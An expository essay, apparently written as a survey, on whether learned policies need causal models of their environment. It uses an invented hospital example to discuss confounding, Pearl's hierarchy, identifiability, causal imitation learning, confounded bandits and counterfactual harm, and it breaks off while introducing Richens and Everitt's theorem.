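# Do learned policies need causal models of their environment?

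## The question and the causal concepts it needs

In machine learning and control theory, a policy is a mapping from what an agent observes to the action it takes. A thermostat's policy compares two temperatures. A self-driving car's policy maps camera images to steering and braking, and a hospital's could map patients' charts to prescriptions. Engineers now mostly learn such mappings from data. They train a network to predict an expert's recorded actions (behavioural cloning), let it act and reinforce whatever earns reward (reinforcement learning), or fit it to a log of other people's decisions and the results that followed.

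A causal model, unlike a policy, is a graph of which variables directly affect which, together with the probabilities of each effect. It can be used to compute the result of setting any variable from outside. The definition of a policy doesn't require a causal model. The hospital's policy could be a table with a chart and a drug in each row. But a good action is good because of what it causes, so there is a long-running disagreement about whether a learned policy can act correctly, and keep doing so when conditions change, without containing a model of what causes what. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of people meaning different things by "containing".

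Regret is a standard measure of how "correctly" a policy acts. It is the expected result of the best achievable policy minus the expected result of the policy in question. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, write it as δ = E[U under π\*] − E[U under π], where π is the policy, π\* the best one and U the utility. "When conditions change" refers to distribution shift, which is any difference between training conditions and conditions of use.

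It also matters who chose the actions in the training data. In observational data, another agent chose them, for reasons the data may not include. In interventional data, the learner or an experimenter set them independently of any hidden causes, for instance by flipping a coin.

### A hospital log

In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients with some disease have a severe form and half have a mild one. The doctors can tell which form a patient has and treat accordingly, but the log records only treatment and recovery, not severity.

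| | Share of patients | Share the doctors treat | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The treatment helps both groups. Among 1,000 patients, the doctors treat 450 severe cases, of whom 225 recover, and 50 mild cases, of whom 45 recover. They leave 50 severe cases untreated, of whom 10 recover, and 450 mild cases, of whom 360 recover. Overall, 270 of the 500 treated patients recover (0.54), compared with 370 of the 500 untreated patients (0.74), so the treatment looks harmful going by the log alone.

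Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, and it is hidden here because the log leaves it out. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), describes a similar doctor, who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if both treatments work equally well, the expensive one is associated with worse outcomes. The survey adds that a network's reliance on such associations is intended behavior, not a defect. That seems right for prediction, since treatment is a very good cue for guessing which patients in the log recovered.

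Recorded recovery rates are a bad guide to action. Suppose an engineer trains a policy to pick whichever action has the higher recorded rate. That policy never treats anyone, and 0.50 of patients recover under it. Treating everyone would give 0.70, so the policy's regret is 0.20. It also does worse than the doctors whose decisions it learned from, who reach 0.64 because they give most of the treatment to the patients who gain most from it. Behavioural cloning would do better than this policy. A clone that cannot see severity can only reproduce the doctors' overall treatment rate of one half, and treating a random half of the patients gives 0.60.

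Collecting more rows does not help, because a million patients would give the same two numbers with smaller error bars. A quantity is identifiable if, under given assumptions, one could compute it from unlimited data of a given kind. The effect of this treatment is not identifiable from this log.

### Seeing and setting

The causal graph of the hospital has three arrows: severity affects treatment, severity affects recovery, and treatment affects recovery. Write s for severity, t for treatment and y for recovery. The probability of any combination then splits into one factor per variable, each depending only on that variable's direct causes:

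P(s, t, y) = P(s) × P(t | s) × P(y | s, t)

An intervention, written do(T = t), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the formula this means deleting the factor for that variable and leaving the rest alone. The doctors' habits, P(t | s), drop out, and what remains is

P(y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(y | s, t)

Weighting severe and mild patients equally gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 with treatment and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 without it. The average among treated patients in the log uses the same recovery rates with different weights. Nine in ten of those patients are severe, so their recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The difference between 0.54 and 0.70 comes entirely from the weights. If the log recorded severity, and severity were the only common cause of treatment and recovery, reweighting the rows would give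 0.70 without an experiment.

A graph can fit the data and still give the wrong result for this calculation. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a farmer who models rain, a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. If the arrows are reversed, so that slipperiness points to rain, the graph still implies the same statistical independences, but only the original graph correctly predicts what happens when someone turns the sprinkler on. In their espresso machine example, the barometer reading is an excellent guide to the pressure in the boiler, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

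Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drug that physicians usually give to patients with hypertension. In the model, only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop hypertension, and the drug helps resistant people and harms the others. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. Survival would be 25% if everyone received the drug and 40% if nobody did.

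The same example shows how much a policy's performance depends on its inputs. By the model's numbers, a policy that could read each patient's hypertension status and treated only those with hypertension would reach about 0.47, better than either blanket rule. Associations among patients with the same hypertension status are enough to find that policy, because once hypertension is known, nothing else links the physicians' choice to the patient's resistance. The invented hospital's patient log does not record hypertension.

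### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, now known as Pearl's hierarchy. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, calls them association, intervention and counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in this same case had another action been taken. In the hospital the levels look like this:

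| Level | Question | Answer | Data that can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association, P(y \| t) | How often do treated patients in the log recover? | 0.54, against 0.74 untreated | The log |
| Intervention, P(y \| do(t)) | How often would patients recover if the hospital treated everyone? | 0.70, against 0.50 if it treated no one | A randomised trial, or a log with severity in it |
| Counterfactual | What share of patients recover if treated and would not recover otherwise? | Somewhere from 0.20 to 0.50 | A trial narrows it but does not settle it |

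Someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones, and someone who can answer interventional questions can answer associational ones by leaving the intervention out. But Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Its sales records do not contain the answer, because past price rises happened under different circumstances.

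Pearl argues that a system stays at the level of association as long as it optimises some property of the observed data, whatever its objective function. The level depends on where the data came from, not on whether the system is a neural network. Two identical networks, one trained on the hospital's log and the other on a randomised trial, will make opposite recommendations. Pearl grants that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that planning systems learn them by trying out their own actions. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning at the interventional level for the same reason.

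### The association reverses

Now suppose the hospital starts assigning treatment by coin flip. In the new log, the recovery rate is 0.70 with treatment and 0.50 without, so the association has changed sign. Only the assignment rule is different; severe cases are as common as before, and each group responds to treatment the same way. Changing the rule is also an intervention, but a milder one than do(T = 1), because it replaces P(t | s) with a coin flip instead of fixing t at one value.

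A network that learned to predict recovery from the old log is now wrong about both groups. It would have had problems even without the coin, because a policy that takes over the doctors' decisions replaces P(t | s) with its own rule, which is itself a distribution shift. The same is true of any policy that learns from other people's decisions and then takes over making them, unless it decides as they did.

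Richens and Everitt treat distribution shifts in general as interventions on the process that generates the data. Moving an object in an image, adding noise to a sensor, and changing the starting conditions of a simulated task all fit this description. They mention some shifts that fit it poorly, such as changes in which variables exist, and selection bias, where the change is in which cases get into the data.

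### What no trial can settle

The counterfactual row of the table needs more explanation, because the gap from 0.20 to 0.50 has nothing to do with sample size. Each patient is one of four types: those who recover only if treated, those who recover either way, those who recover in neither case, and those who recover only if left alone. A trial measures how many recover in each arm. It never observes one patient in both. Here are two populations that give identical trials:

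| | Only if treated | Either way | Neither way | Only if untreated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Population B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In population A the treatment hurts nobody, but in population B it stops three patients in ten from recovering. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive exact limits on the share of patients who recover only because of treatment. From a trial alone, this share is at least 0.20, the difference between the recovery rates in the two arms (0.70 − 0.50), and at most 0.50, the smaller of the recovery rate with treatment (0.70) and the failure rate without it (0.50).

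Although the log is misleading, it limits the share of patients who recover only if treated. Each such patient must appear in it as either treated and recovered (0.27 of all patients) or untreated and not recovered (0.13), so the share cannot exceed 0.40. The combined data therefore rule out population B. If we also assume that the treatment never prevents a recovery, the formulas of Tian and Pearl give a share of exactly 0.20.

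The limits need no causal graph. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) restates that they assume nothing about causal structure beyond consistency with the data. Extra knowledge tightens them. For example, a trial that recorded severity would allow separate limits of 0.30 to 0.50 for severe cases and 0.10 to 0.20 for mild ones, which average to 0.20 to 0.35.

A policy needs none of this counterfactual information if the aim is to maximise recoveries. Treating everyone is the best rule in both populations, and withholding treatment has a regret of 0.20 in both. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically looking forward and counterfactual ones as looking back, and choosing an action is forward-looking. Counterfactuals matter when the objective itself refers to them, for example if the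 hospital counts a harm done by treatment as worse than a missed recovery, or when someone judges past decisions. In the hypertension example, Bareinboim and colleagues compute that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated survivors would have died of it. The physicians had chosen well, although the drug is harmful on average. Establishing this takes a full causal model, because no experiment can directly show what would have happened to the same patients under the other treatment.

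### What "need" can mean

The claim that a policy needs a causal model may be about the people who prepare its training data. In the hospital, a statistician has to suspect that the log omits a confounder. They can then run a trial, or find the severity records and reweight the data. The resulting policy is a single constant, "treat", which has zero regret and contains no causal model. The statistician had all the causal knowledge and used it to choose the data.

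A stronger claim is that the policy encodes the causal model, meaning that a fixed procedure could recover the model just by querying the policy's choices. The constant policy fails this test because it gives the same answer to every query. In a harder version of the task, the treatment has a side effect that the hospital considers as bad as losing k recoveries per patient treated, and the policy receives both k and p, the current share of severe cases. Treating a random patient adds 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p) recoveries on average, so a policy with zero regret treats when this exceeds k and withholds treatment when it is less than k.

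An outsider who knows that there are two groups, but not how well the treatment works in either, can now find out by querying the policy at two values of k. The policy begins to treat when p passes 0.50 at k = 0.20, and when p passes 0.25 at k = 0.15. These switching points give two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is an effect of 0.3 in severe cases and 0.1 in mild ones. These effects are only part of a causal model. The recovery rates without treatment don't affect the policy's choice, so no query of this kind can reveal them.

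Richens and Everitt use this encoded sense when they call a sufficiently robust policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. They mean that an observer could work out the model from the policy's behaviour, which leaves open how the policy produces that behaviour.

The most demanding claim is that the model is represented internally, meaning that it is present in the network's activations and the network uses it to choose actions. A policy can encode a model without representing it in this sense. For example, a table could store the right action for every pair of k and p, rounded to two decimals. The outsider's queries would recover the two effects almost as well as before, though nothing in the table computes an effect. Presence in the activations is not enough either, because a network might carry a trace of severity that has no influence on what it prescribes. To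 establish this kind of need, researchers have to examine the network's internals and change them.

Authors often shift from one sense to another. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) make a claim about encoding when they write, in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, that reinforcement learning without an explicit model of the environment still captures the environment's dynamics implicitly, in the learned policy or in its estimates of future reward. In the next sentence they conclude that such learning has to "inherently understand the consequences of actions", which sounds like a claim about what goes on inside the agent.

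The term "world model" can also mislead. In reinforcement learning it usually means a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the action taken. A transition model that is correct for every state and action predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. But it need not contain a graph of which parts of the state affect which, so it may not help predict what happens when something other than the agent changes one of those parts.

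### Three views

Pearl gives the bluntest statement of the view that causal models are necessary, writing that the problem of robustness "requires a causal model of the environment". He reasons that adjusting to a change requires knowing which mechanism changed, and associations don't carry that information. In the hospital example, someone who only sees recovery among treated patients rise from 0.54 to 0.70 can't tell whether the drug got better or the doctors started choosing patients differently. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this view. Their theorem is that any agent with low regret across a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its architecture or training. Gupta and colleagues argue on practical grounds that robots need causal models, because they have to predict the results of physical actions in places they have never been.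 Pearl's argument doesn't fully support his claim, since it shows only that somebody needs causal knowledge in order to adjust to a change. Richens and Everitt's theorem is meant to show that the policy itself must have that knowledge.

Others hold that broad training suffices. They point to agents that cope with a wide range of tasks and environments although nobody gave them a causal model or explicitly trained them to learn one. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that deep learning has many inductive biases (built-in tendencies to prefer some solutions over others) unrelated to causal graphs, and that in many real settings these might be enough to find a policy with low regret. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) provided experimental support in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained agents purely by imitating an expert who experimented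 first and then acted on the results. At test time the agents could run their own experiments, and they were able to discover and exploit causal links absent from all their training data. Someone who thinks causal models are necessary can answer that an agent which experiments and then uses what it finds has built a causal model during the test. Lampinen and colleagues would probably agree, since they describe their agents as inferring causal structure. The two camps still disagree about whether anyone has to design causal machinery into the agent, or whether enough varied data will produce whatever is required.

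A third position is that the answer depends on the task and on the shift. Suppose the hospital's share of severe cases goes from 50% to 80%. "Treat" is still the best rule, because the treatment helps both groups, and following it requires no causal model. Suppose instead that a new strain cuts recovery among treated mild cases from 0.9 to 0.3. Treating everyone now yields 0.40, compared with 0.50 for treating no one, so the constant policy has a regret of 0.10, which it cannot detect. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017) gives a similar example about prediction, using measurements on mice before and after exposure to a drug. One measured variable predicts the target equally well in both conditions. A second becomes unreliable under the drug, and adding it to the first can make the predictions arbitrarily bad, however much data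 there is. Which variables are safe to use depends on what the drug acts on. The theorem of Richens and Everitt is also compatible with this position. It covers agents that are robust to interventions on every variable in the environment, in tasks where the best action depends on the environment's probabilities and the agent's decision does not itself alter the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned correspondingly less of the causal model.

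## Proofs about what recorded and experimental data can teach

The hospital log boils down to four numbers. Of all patients, 27% received the treatment and recovered, 23% received it and did not recover, 37% recovered without it, and 13% went without it and stayed ill. The hospital described above would produce these shares, but so would at least two others:

| Hospital | What links treatment and recovery | Recovery if all receive treatment | Recovery if none do | Best policy |
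|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Doctors treat mostly severe cases, and the treatment helps | 0.70 | 0.50 | Treat everyone |
| Coin-flip | Doctors choose at random, and the treatment harms | 0.54 | 0.74 | Treat no one |
| Inert | A hidden trait decides both, and the treatment does nothing | 0.64 | 0.64 | Either |

No learning procedure can determine from the log alone which hospital produced it. Any log could have come from a hospital where no recorded variable affects any other. In one such hospital, a hidden variable determines everything the log records. It has one value for each kind of row, and each value occurs as often as that row does. Bareinboim and colleagues use this construction in proving what they call the causal hierarchy theorem. They also give an example of the opposite case, where the log shows no association but the treatment works. A quarter of the patients would recover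 only if treated, and the doctors never treat them. Half of the treated and half of the untreated recover, yet treating everyone would raise recovery from 1/2 to 3/4.

The theorem is about structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random background factors. One level of Pearl's hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that matches the true one on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level questions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them.

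*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) confirms that observational probabilities never determine all the interventional ones without assumptions. Exceptions arise only in the step from experiments to counterfactuals. For example, if one variable copies another, experiments on the two settle every counterfactual about them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows that even deterministic models can reproduce the same history but predict different results from interventions.

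The theorem covers all interventional questions at once, but a policy may need to know only which action is better. Without assumptions, a log with two actions and two outcomes can never show that one action is better on average. In the hospital, 0.27 of all patients were treated and recovered. The untreated half might all have recovered with treatment, or none of them might have, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate between 0.27 and 0.77. By the same reasoning, treating no one would give a rate between 0.37 and 0.87. The effect of treatment is therefore between −0.60 and +0.40. For any such log, this range is exactly 1 wide and includes zero (no effect).

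### What an engineer has to add

Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. Much of the field's work is finding assumptions that rule out rival models, such as the coin-flip and inert hospitals, and so make the answer computable.

The simplest exception is adjustment for recorded confounders. If the log includes severity, averaging the recovery rates for severe and mild patients, weighted by each group's share of all patients, gives the true rates of 0.70 with treatment and 0.50 without. This requires both treated and untreated patients in each group. Severity must also be the only common cause of treatment and recovery, which nobody can check from the log.

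Adjusting for more variables can bias the estimate of a treatment's effect. Suppose the log also shows who went home within a week, and that every patient who recovered did so and no one else did. A network that predicts recovery from this column is right every time. But adjusting for the column gives an effect of zero, because everyone who went home recovered and nobody else did, whether or not they were treated. *Everything Is Prediction* calls this the classic pathology, in which a variable is highly predictive because it is a consequence of the outcome. The paper argues more generally that no level of predictive accuracy is enough to get from P(y | t) to P(y | do(t)) without assumptions that are not themselves predictive.

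The direction of the arrows is one such assumption, as in the sprinkler example. Bareinboim and colleagues give a version with two chains of binary variables. In one, Z is a noisy copy of X and Y is a noisy copy of Z. In the other, the copying runs from Y to Z to X. With suitable error rates, the two chains have the same joint distribution. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.50 in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues add that one can often recover parts of the graph from observational data, but only with further assumptions, such as that the data contain no coincidental independences.

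When the logging policy is known, reweighting gets the same answer as adjustment. Suppose the hospital recorded each patient's probability of being treated (0.9 or 0.1), but not the reason for it. Reweighting divides each recovery by the probability of the action the patient received. Among the treated, 225 severe and 45 mild patients recovered, which gives 225/0.9 + 45/0.1 = 700 recoveries per 1,000 patients, or 0.70 again. Among the untreated, 10 severe and 360 mild patients recovered, which gives 10/0.1 + 360/0.9 = 500, or 0.50 again. The probabilities have to reflect everything the doctors used to decide. Dividing by the overall treatment rate of 0.5 returns the misleading 0.54 for treatment. Reweighting suits logs where software made the choices and stored its own probabilities.

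Sometimes even a hidden confounder does no damage. Suppose the treatment works only by lowering some blood marker that the log records, and severity affects the marker only through the doctors' choice. The log then reveals how treatment changes the marker w, and, after adjustment for treatment, how the marker changes recovery. Putting the two together gives what causal researchers call the front-door formula:

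P(y | do(t)) = Σ_w P(w | t) × Σ_t′ P(y | w, t′) × P(t′)

### Agents that choose their own actions

An agent that explores generates its own data. Suppose a learning system takes over prescribing and treats a random half of the patients. This is an intervention on treatment, because severity no longer influences who receives it. The system records recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.50 in the two groups, and it needs no causal graph to interpret them.

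The system can favour actions that have worked so far, provided its choices depend only on inputs it has stored and on random numbers, and every action keeps some chance of being taken. Its records then contain every common cause of action and outcome, so reweighting applies. This fails if, for instance, nurses override the system when a patient looks bad and the records don't show it.

But the system has randomised only treatment. Suppose that severe cases have a fever and mild ones don't, that the system observes temperature but not severity, and that treatment has a side effect as bad as losing 0.2 recoveries per patient. The system correctly learns from exploration that treatment adds 0.3 recoveries per patient with a fever and 0.1 per patient without one, so it treats only those with a fever. Then the nurses start giving everyone paracetamol, which removes the fevers but doesn't make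 the cases less severe. The system stops treating severe patients, and each loses a net benefit equivalent to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 recoveries.

More exploration beforehand would not have prevented this. In another hospital, the fever itself might make the treatment work, and the system would be right to stop. Every treatment experiment would give the same results in both hospitals, and the results would differ only if someone changed a patient's temperature. An agent that can change more of its environment has less of this problem. For example, a robot that can pick things up can also experiment on their positions. But it still learns only about what its actions can change and whatever else happened to vary while it was learning.

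### Copying an expert who saw more

An engineer who can neither run a trial nor get a usable log of outcomes may fall back on imitation, hoping that a policy that acts like a good expert will do as well as the expert. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out when this holds even though the expert saw something the learner cannot see.

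Their example uses drone footage of a highway. The learner sees the speeds and positions of the cars, Z, and the driver's acceleration, X. The driver also sees the tail light of the car in front, L, which is invisible from the air. Nobody records the reward, Y. In a toy version, every variable is 0 or 1, and the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the value of Z. The right action is 1 if Z and L agree and 0 if they differ. The driver always chooses the right action and earns a reward of 1. From the air, the driver seems to accelerate at random, and a clone that reproduces this behaviour perfectly earns 0.5 on average.

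Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the recorded data, a policy that matches it in every model compatible with the causal graph. They prove that this is possible exactly when some set of variables visible to the learner passes a graphical test. A set passes if, after the arrows leaving the action are removed from the graph, the action and the reward are independent given the values of the variables in the set.

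| Graph | Arrows into the reward Y | Connection left after the deletion, given Z | Imitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail light matters to the outcome | From X, Z and L | X ← L → Y | No |
| Tail light matters only to the driver | From X and Z | None | Yes |

In the second graph, the clone reproduces the right mix of actions for each traffic situation but pairs them with the wrong lights. The lights don't affect the reward, so this mismatch doesn't hurt the clone's performance, and the driver gained nothing from watching them either. The theorem guarantees that the clone matches the expert's performance, whether that performance is good or bad.

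The hospital fails the test, since severity affects both treatment and recovery. Treating a random 70% of patients would match the doctors' recovery rate of 0.64, since 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.64. But in the coin-flip hospital, which has the same log, matching the doctors means treating 50%. No single rate works in both, so the learner can't compute the right rate from the log.

Zhang and colleagues show that a learner may be unable to imitate an expert even when the effects of actions are identifiable, and may be able to when they are not. In one of their models, the expert sees a coin that is hidden from the learner, matches each action to it, and earns 1. Every policy available to the learner earns 0.5, even if the learner knows exactly what each action does, because it can't see the coin. In another model, the reward is unobserved and the effect of actions on it is not identifiable, yet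 the learner can imitate the expert by taking each action as often as the expert does overall.

In some cases where the graph alone is not enough, the probabilities in the data make it possible to match the expert. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor affects both action and outcome, but the front-door formula applies. The expert succeeds 82% of the time. By this formula, always choosing action 0 would also succeed 82% of the time, while cloning the expert's mix of actions would succeed only about 70%.

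They also tested their approach in a simulation based on real highway recordings. The learner could now see a car on the left braking, which was related to the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. A policy that used only the front car's speed came within 0.002 of the expert's reward distribution (summed absolute difference), while one that also used the braking was off by 0.29. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to sequences of decisions, and *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends it to cases in which some dependences hold only in certain contexts. Later experiments show that imitators do pick up wrong cues in practice.

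All of these tests take the causal graph as given. When the graphical test succeeds, the resulting policy is an ordinary conditional probability, P(x | z). Causal knowledge from the graph is used to choose the policy's inputs, but the graph itself is not part of the policy.

### When the agent's inclination is evidence

So far, experiments have been the remedy for a misleading log. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), describe a casino where an experiment is not enough. It has two slot machines, M1 and M2, which can sense whether a gambler is drunk. Sober gamblers go for M1 when the lights aren't blinking and for M2 when they are, and drunk gamblers do the reverse. The gamblers don't know this about themselves. The casino sets the chance of winning accordingly, with an asterisk marking the machine the gambler is inclined to play:

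| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10\* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20\* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10\* | 0.20\* | 0.40 |

All four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigns machines by coin flip finds that both pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Neither the casino's records nor the inspector's trial gives any reason to prefer a machine.

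Together they do. The inspector's win rate of 0.30 for M2 averages over two groups of equal size. Gamblers who wanted M2 win on it with probability 0.15, and gamblers who wanted M1 win on it with an unknown probability q. So 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, which gives q = 0.45. This q is a counterfactual, the chance of winning on M2 for a person who was about to play M1. Gamblers who want M1 should therefore play M2, and by symmetry those who want M2 should play M1. This rule wins 45% of the time, as often as the best rule for someone who could see both the drunkenness and the lights.

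Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. Thompson sampling, a standard method that plays each machine in proportion to how likely it currently seems to be the best, had a total regret of 150, the same as random play (1,000 × 0.15). A version that took the gambler's inclination as an ordinary input had a regret of 11. Their own version, which also started from the casino's records, had a regret of about 1.

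Most of the improvement came from recording the gambler's inclination as an input. An experiment can then show what happens when a gambler with a given inclination plays a given machine. Counterfactual reasoning contributed the idea of recording the inclination and made learning faster at the start. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl object that not every variable is a legitimate input for this purpose, and that deciding which ones are requires knowing how the data arose. That's a fair point, but again it is the designer who needs this knowledge.

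The trick also requires that hidden causes influence the inclination. If a network's choice depends only on its stored inputs, its inclination adds no information to them. The trick can help software that advises people. In the hospital with the side effect of 0.20, a system that cannot see severity could ask what the doctor intends to do. If the doctor intends to treat, the patient is probably severely ill, and treatment adds 0.28 recoveries on average. Otherwise it adds 0.12. Following the doctor's intention is worth 0.04 recoveries per patient more than treating everyone or no one.

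### Objectives that mention harm

Some objectives are counterfactual by definition. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of the people who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues expect doctors to prefer the first treatment, but a policy that maximises survival could choose either.

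They define the harm of an action as the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action, counting only the cases where the default would have been better. Benefit is the expected amount by which the person is better off under the chosen action, counting only the cases where that action is better. The gain in expected utility over the default equals benefit minus harm, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for the first and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second). A harm-averse agent maximises V = U − λh instead of the utility U, where h is the harm and λ is the extra weight given to it. With any λ above zero, the agent prefers the first treatment.

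No trial can determine h. A trial of either treatment could establish only that between 0 and 20% of patients die because of it. The two populations from the previous section, which give identical trial results, show that the value of h can change the best action. With λ = 1, treating everyone in population A scores 0.70, compared with 0.50 for withholding treatment. In population B, where treatment stops 30% of patients from recovering, treating everyone scores only 0.40, so withholding treatment is better. Although the log is misleading, combining it with the trial limits the harm to 0.20, so treating everyone scores at least 0.50 and is never the worse choice.

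Richens and colleagues go further, claiming that standard learning algorithms are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain distribution shifts. For simplicity, their theoretical results assume no hidden confounders. They also used their method to choose drug doses, based on a dose-response model fitted to trial data, and report that it found much less harmful doses without loss of efficacy. Their figures for harm depend on that model because they can't be calculated from the trial data alone.

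*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm differently. It builds on accounts in which an action harms someone only if it causes the bad outcome, and it measures outcomes against a default utility. The definitions give different results when there is a backup. If a second doctor would have given the same fatal drug, the first doctor's act leaves the patient no worse off, even though it caused the death. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formalises both kinds of account relative to an agent's internal model. Under either kind, someone needs a causal model to compute the harm.

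### Decisions that need only a forecast

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argue that many decisions don't require causal inference at all. They contrast a policymaker in a drought, who is considering paying for a rain dance, with one who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. Let D be the decision, Y the weather and Π the payoff. A change in D changes the payoff in two ways:

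dΠ/dD = ∂Π/∂D + (∂Π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂D)

Whether to do a rain dance depends on ∂Y/∂D, the effect of dancing on rain, which is a causal question. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂Y/∂D is zero and the decision depends only on ∂Π/∂D, the value of carrying the umbrella. That value depends on whether it will rain, so a forecast is enough, and the barometer can provide one even though changing its reading would not change the weather. The same paper applies the idea to hip and knee replacements, whose benefit depends on the patient living long enough to enjoy it.

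This seems right, and it means a policy can have zero regret on some tasks by learning only associations. But the decision-maker must already know that umbrellas keep people dry and don't affect the weather. The designer supplies both of these causal facts by defining the payoff. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* criticises the clean division for not explicitly recognising the step from prediction to intervention. A school may correctly predict which students will drop out without knowing what would help them.

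The other danger is using a forecast for a decision that does affect the outcome. As *From algorithms to action* points out, models that predict patients' outcomes rely on doctors continuing to make the same treatment decisions. In the hospital, 47% of severe patients recover, because the doctors treat nine in ten of them. If administrators concluded from this that severe cases were a poor use of the treatment and stopped treating them, the recovery rate would fall to 20%.

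### Finite data and learning biases

Identifiability proofs assume unlimited data. Adjusting for severity identifies the effect of 0.20 in the hospital, and with 1,000 patients the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, not much larger than the 0.03 of a randomised trial of the same size. If the doctors had instead treated 99% of severe cases and 1% of mild ones, the effect would still be identifiable, but the estimate would depend on five untreated severe patients and five treated mild ones. Its standard error would be about 0.11, so many such logs would not clearly show that the treatment helps.

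This problem is much worse with real charts. Thirty yes-or-no entries allow more than a billion different charts, so almost no patient has an exact match who received the other treatment. A network has to fill the gaps by treating some charts as similar to others. How well this works depends on the network's learning biases, such as a preference for smooth or simple functions. The proofs don't account for these biases because they are not assumptions about what causes what.

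Such biases can also work in the learner's favour. A proof of non-identifiability shows that two models fit the data and disagree about an intervention, but not that a given learner will settle on the wrong one. If a network's preference for simple solutions happens to suit the environment, the network may act well even though the data don't guarantee it. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows how much information such a bias could have to supply. It constructs a family of systems of growing size n in which the answers to all observational questions can be described in a constant number of bits, while describing the interventional answers takes a number of bits proportional to n². These are worst cases, and a policy that only has to pick the better of two treatments needs a single bit. But in such a family, even unlimited observational data cannot supply the missing bits, which have to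 come from experiments, a designer, or a bias that happens to fit.

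## The proof that adapting to many changed environments requires a causal model

The proofs in the previous section concern what a learner can work out from its data, but they don't settle whether an agent that already acts well, however it came to do so, must have a causal model. The best-known early result on that question comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which people often cite as proof that any good controller needs a model of the thing it controls.

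The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt point out that it only establishes that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. A constant function fits this description, so the regulator could be trivial, as John Wentworth observed in 2021. The hospital policy that treats everyone would count as a good regulator, though nobody could learn from it how common severe cases are or how much the treatment helps.

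A constant policy can be optimal when the task never requires a different action. Richens and Everitt therefore require their agent to do well in a very large set of altered versions of the environment, not just in the original.

### The set-up and the theorem

An environment here is a set of variables with a causal graph, and the set must include every common cause of its members. The agent observes some or none of these variables and makes a decision D. A utility function scores the decision, given the values of the variables. The agent need not know anything about the graph at the start.

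The alterations are local interventions. A local intervention σ applies a fixed rule f to the value of one variable, without regard to any other variable:

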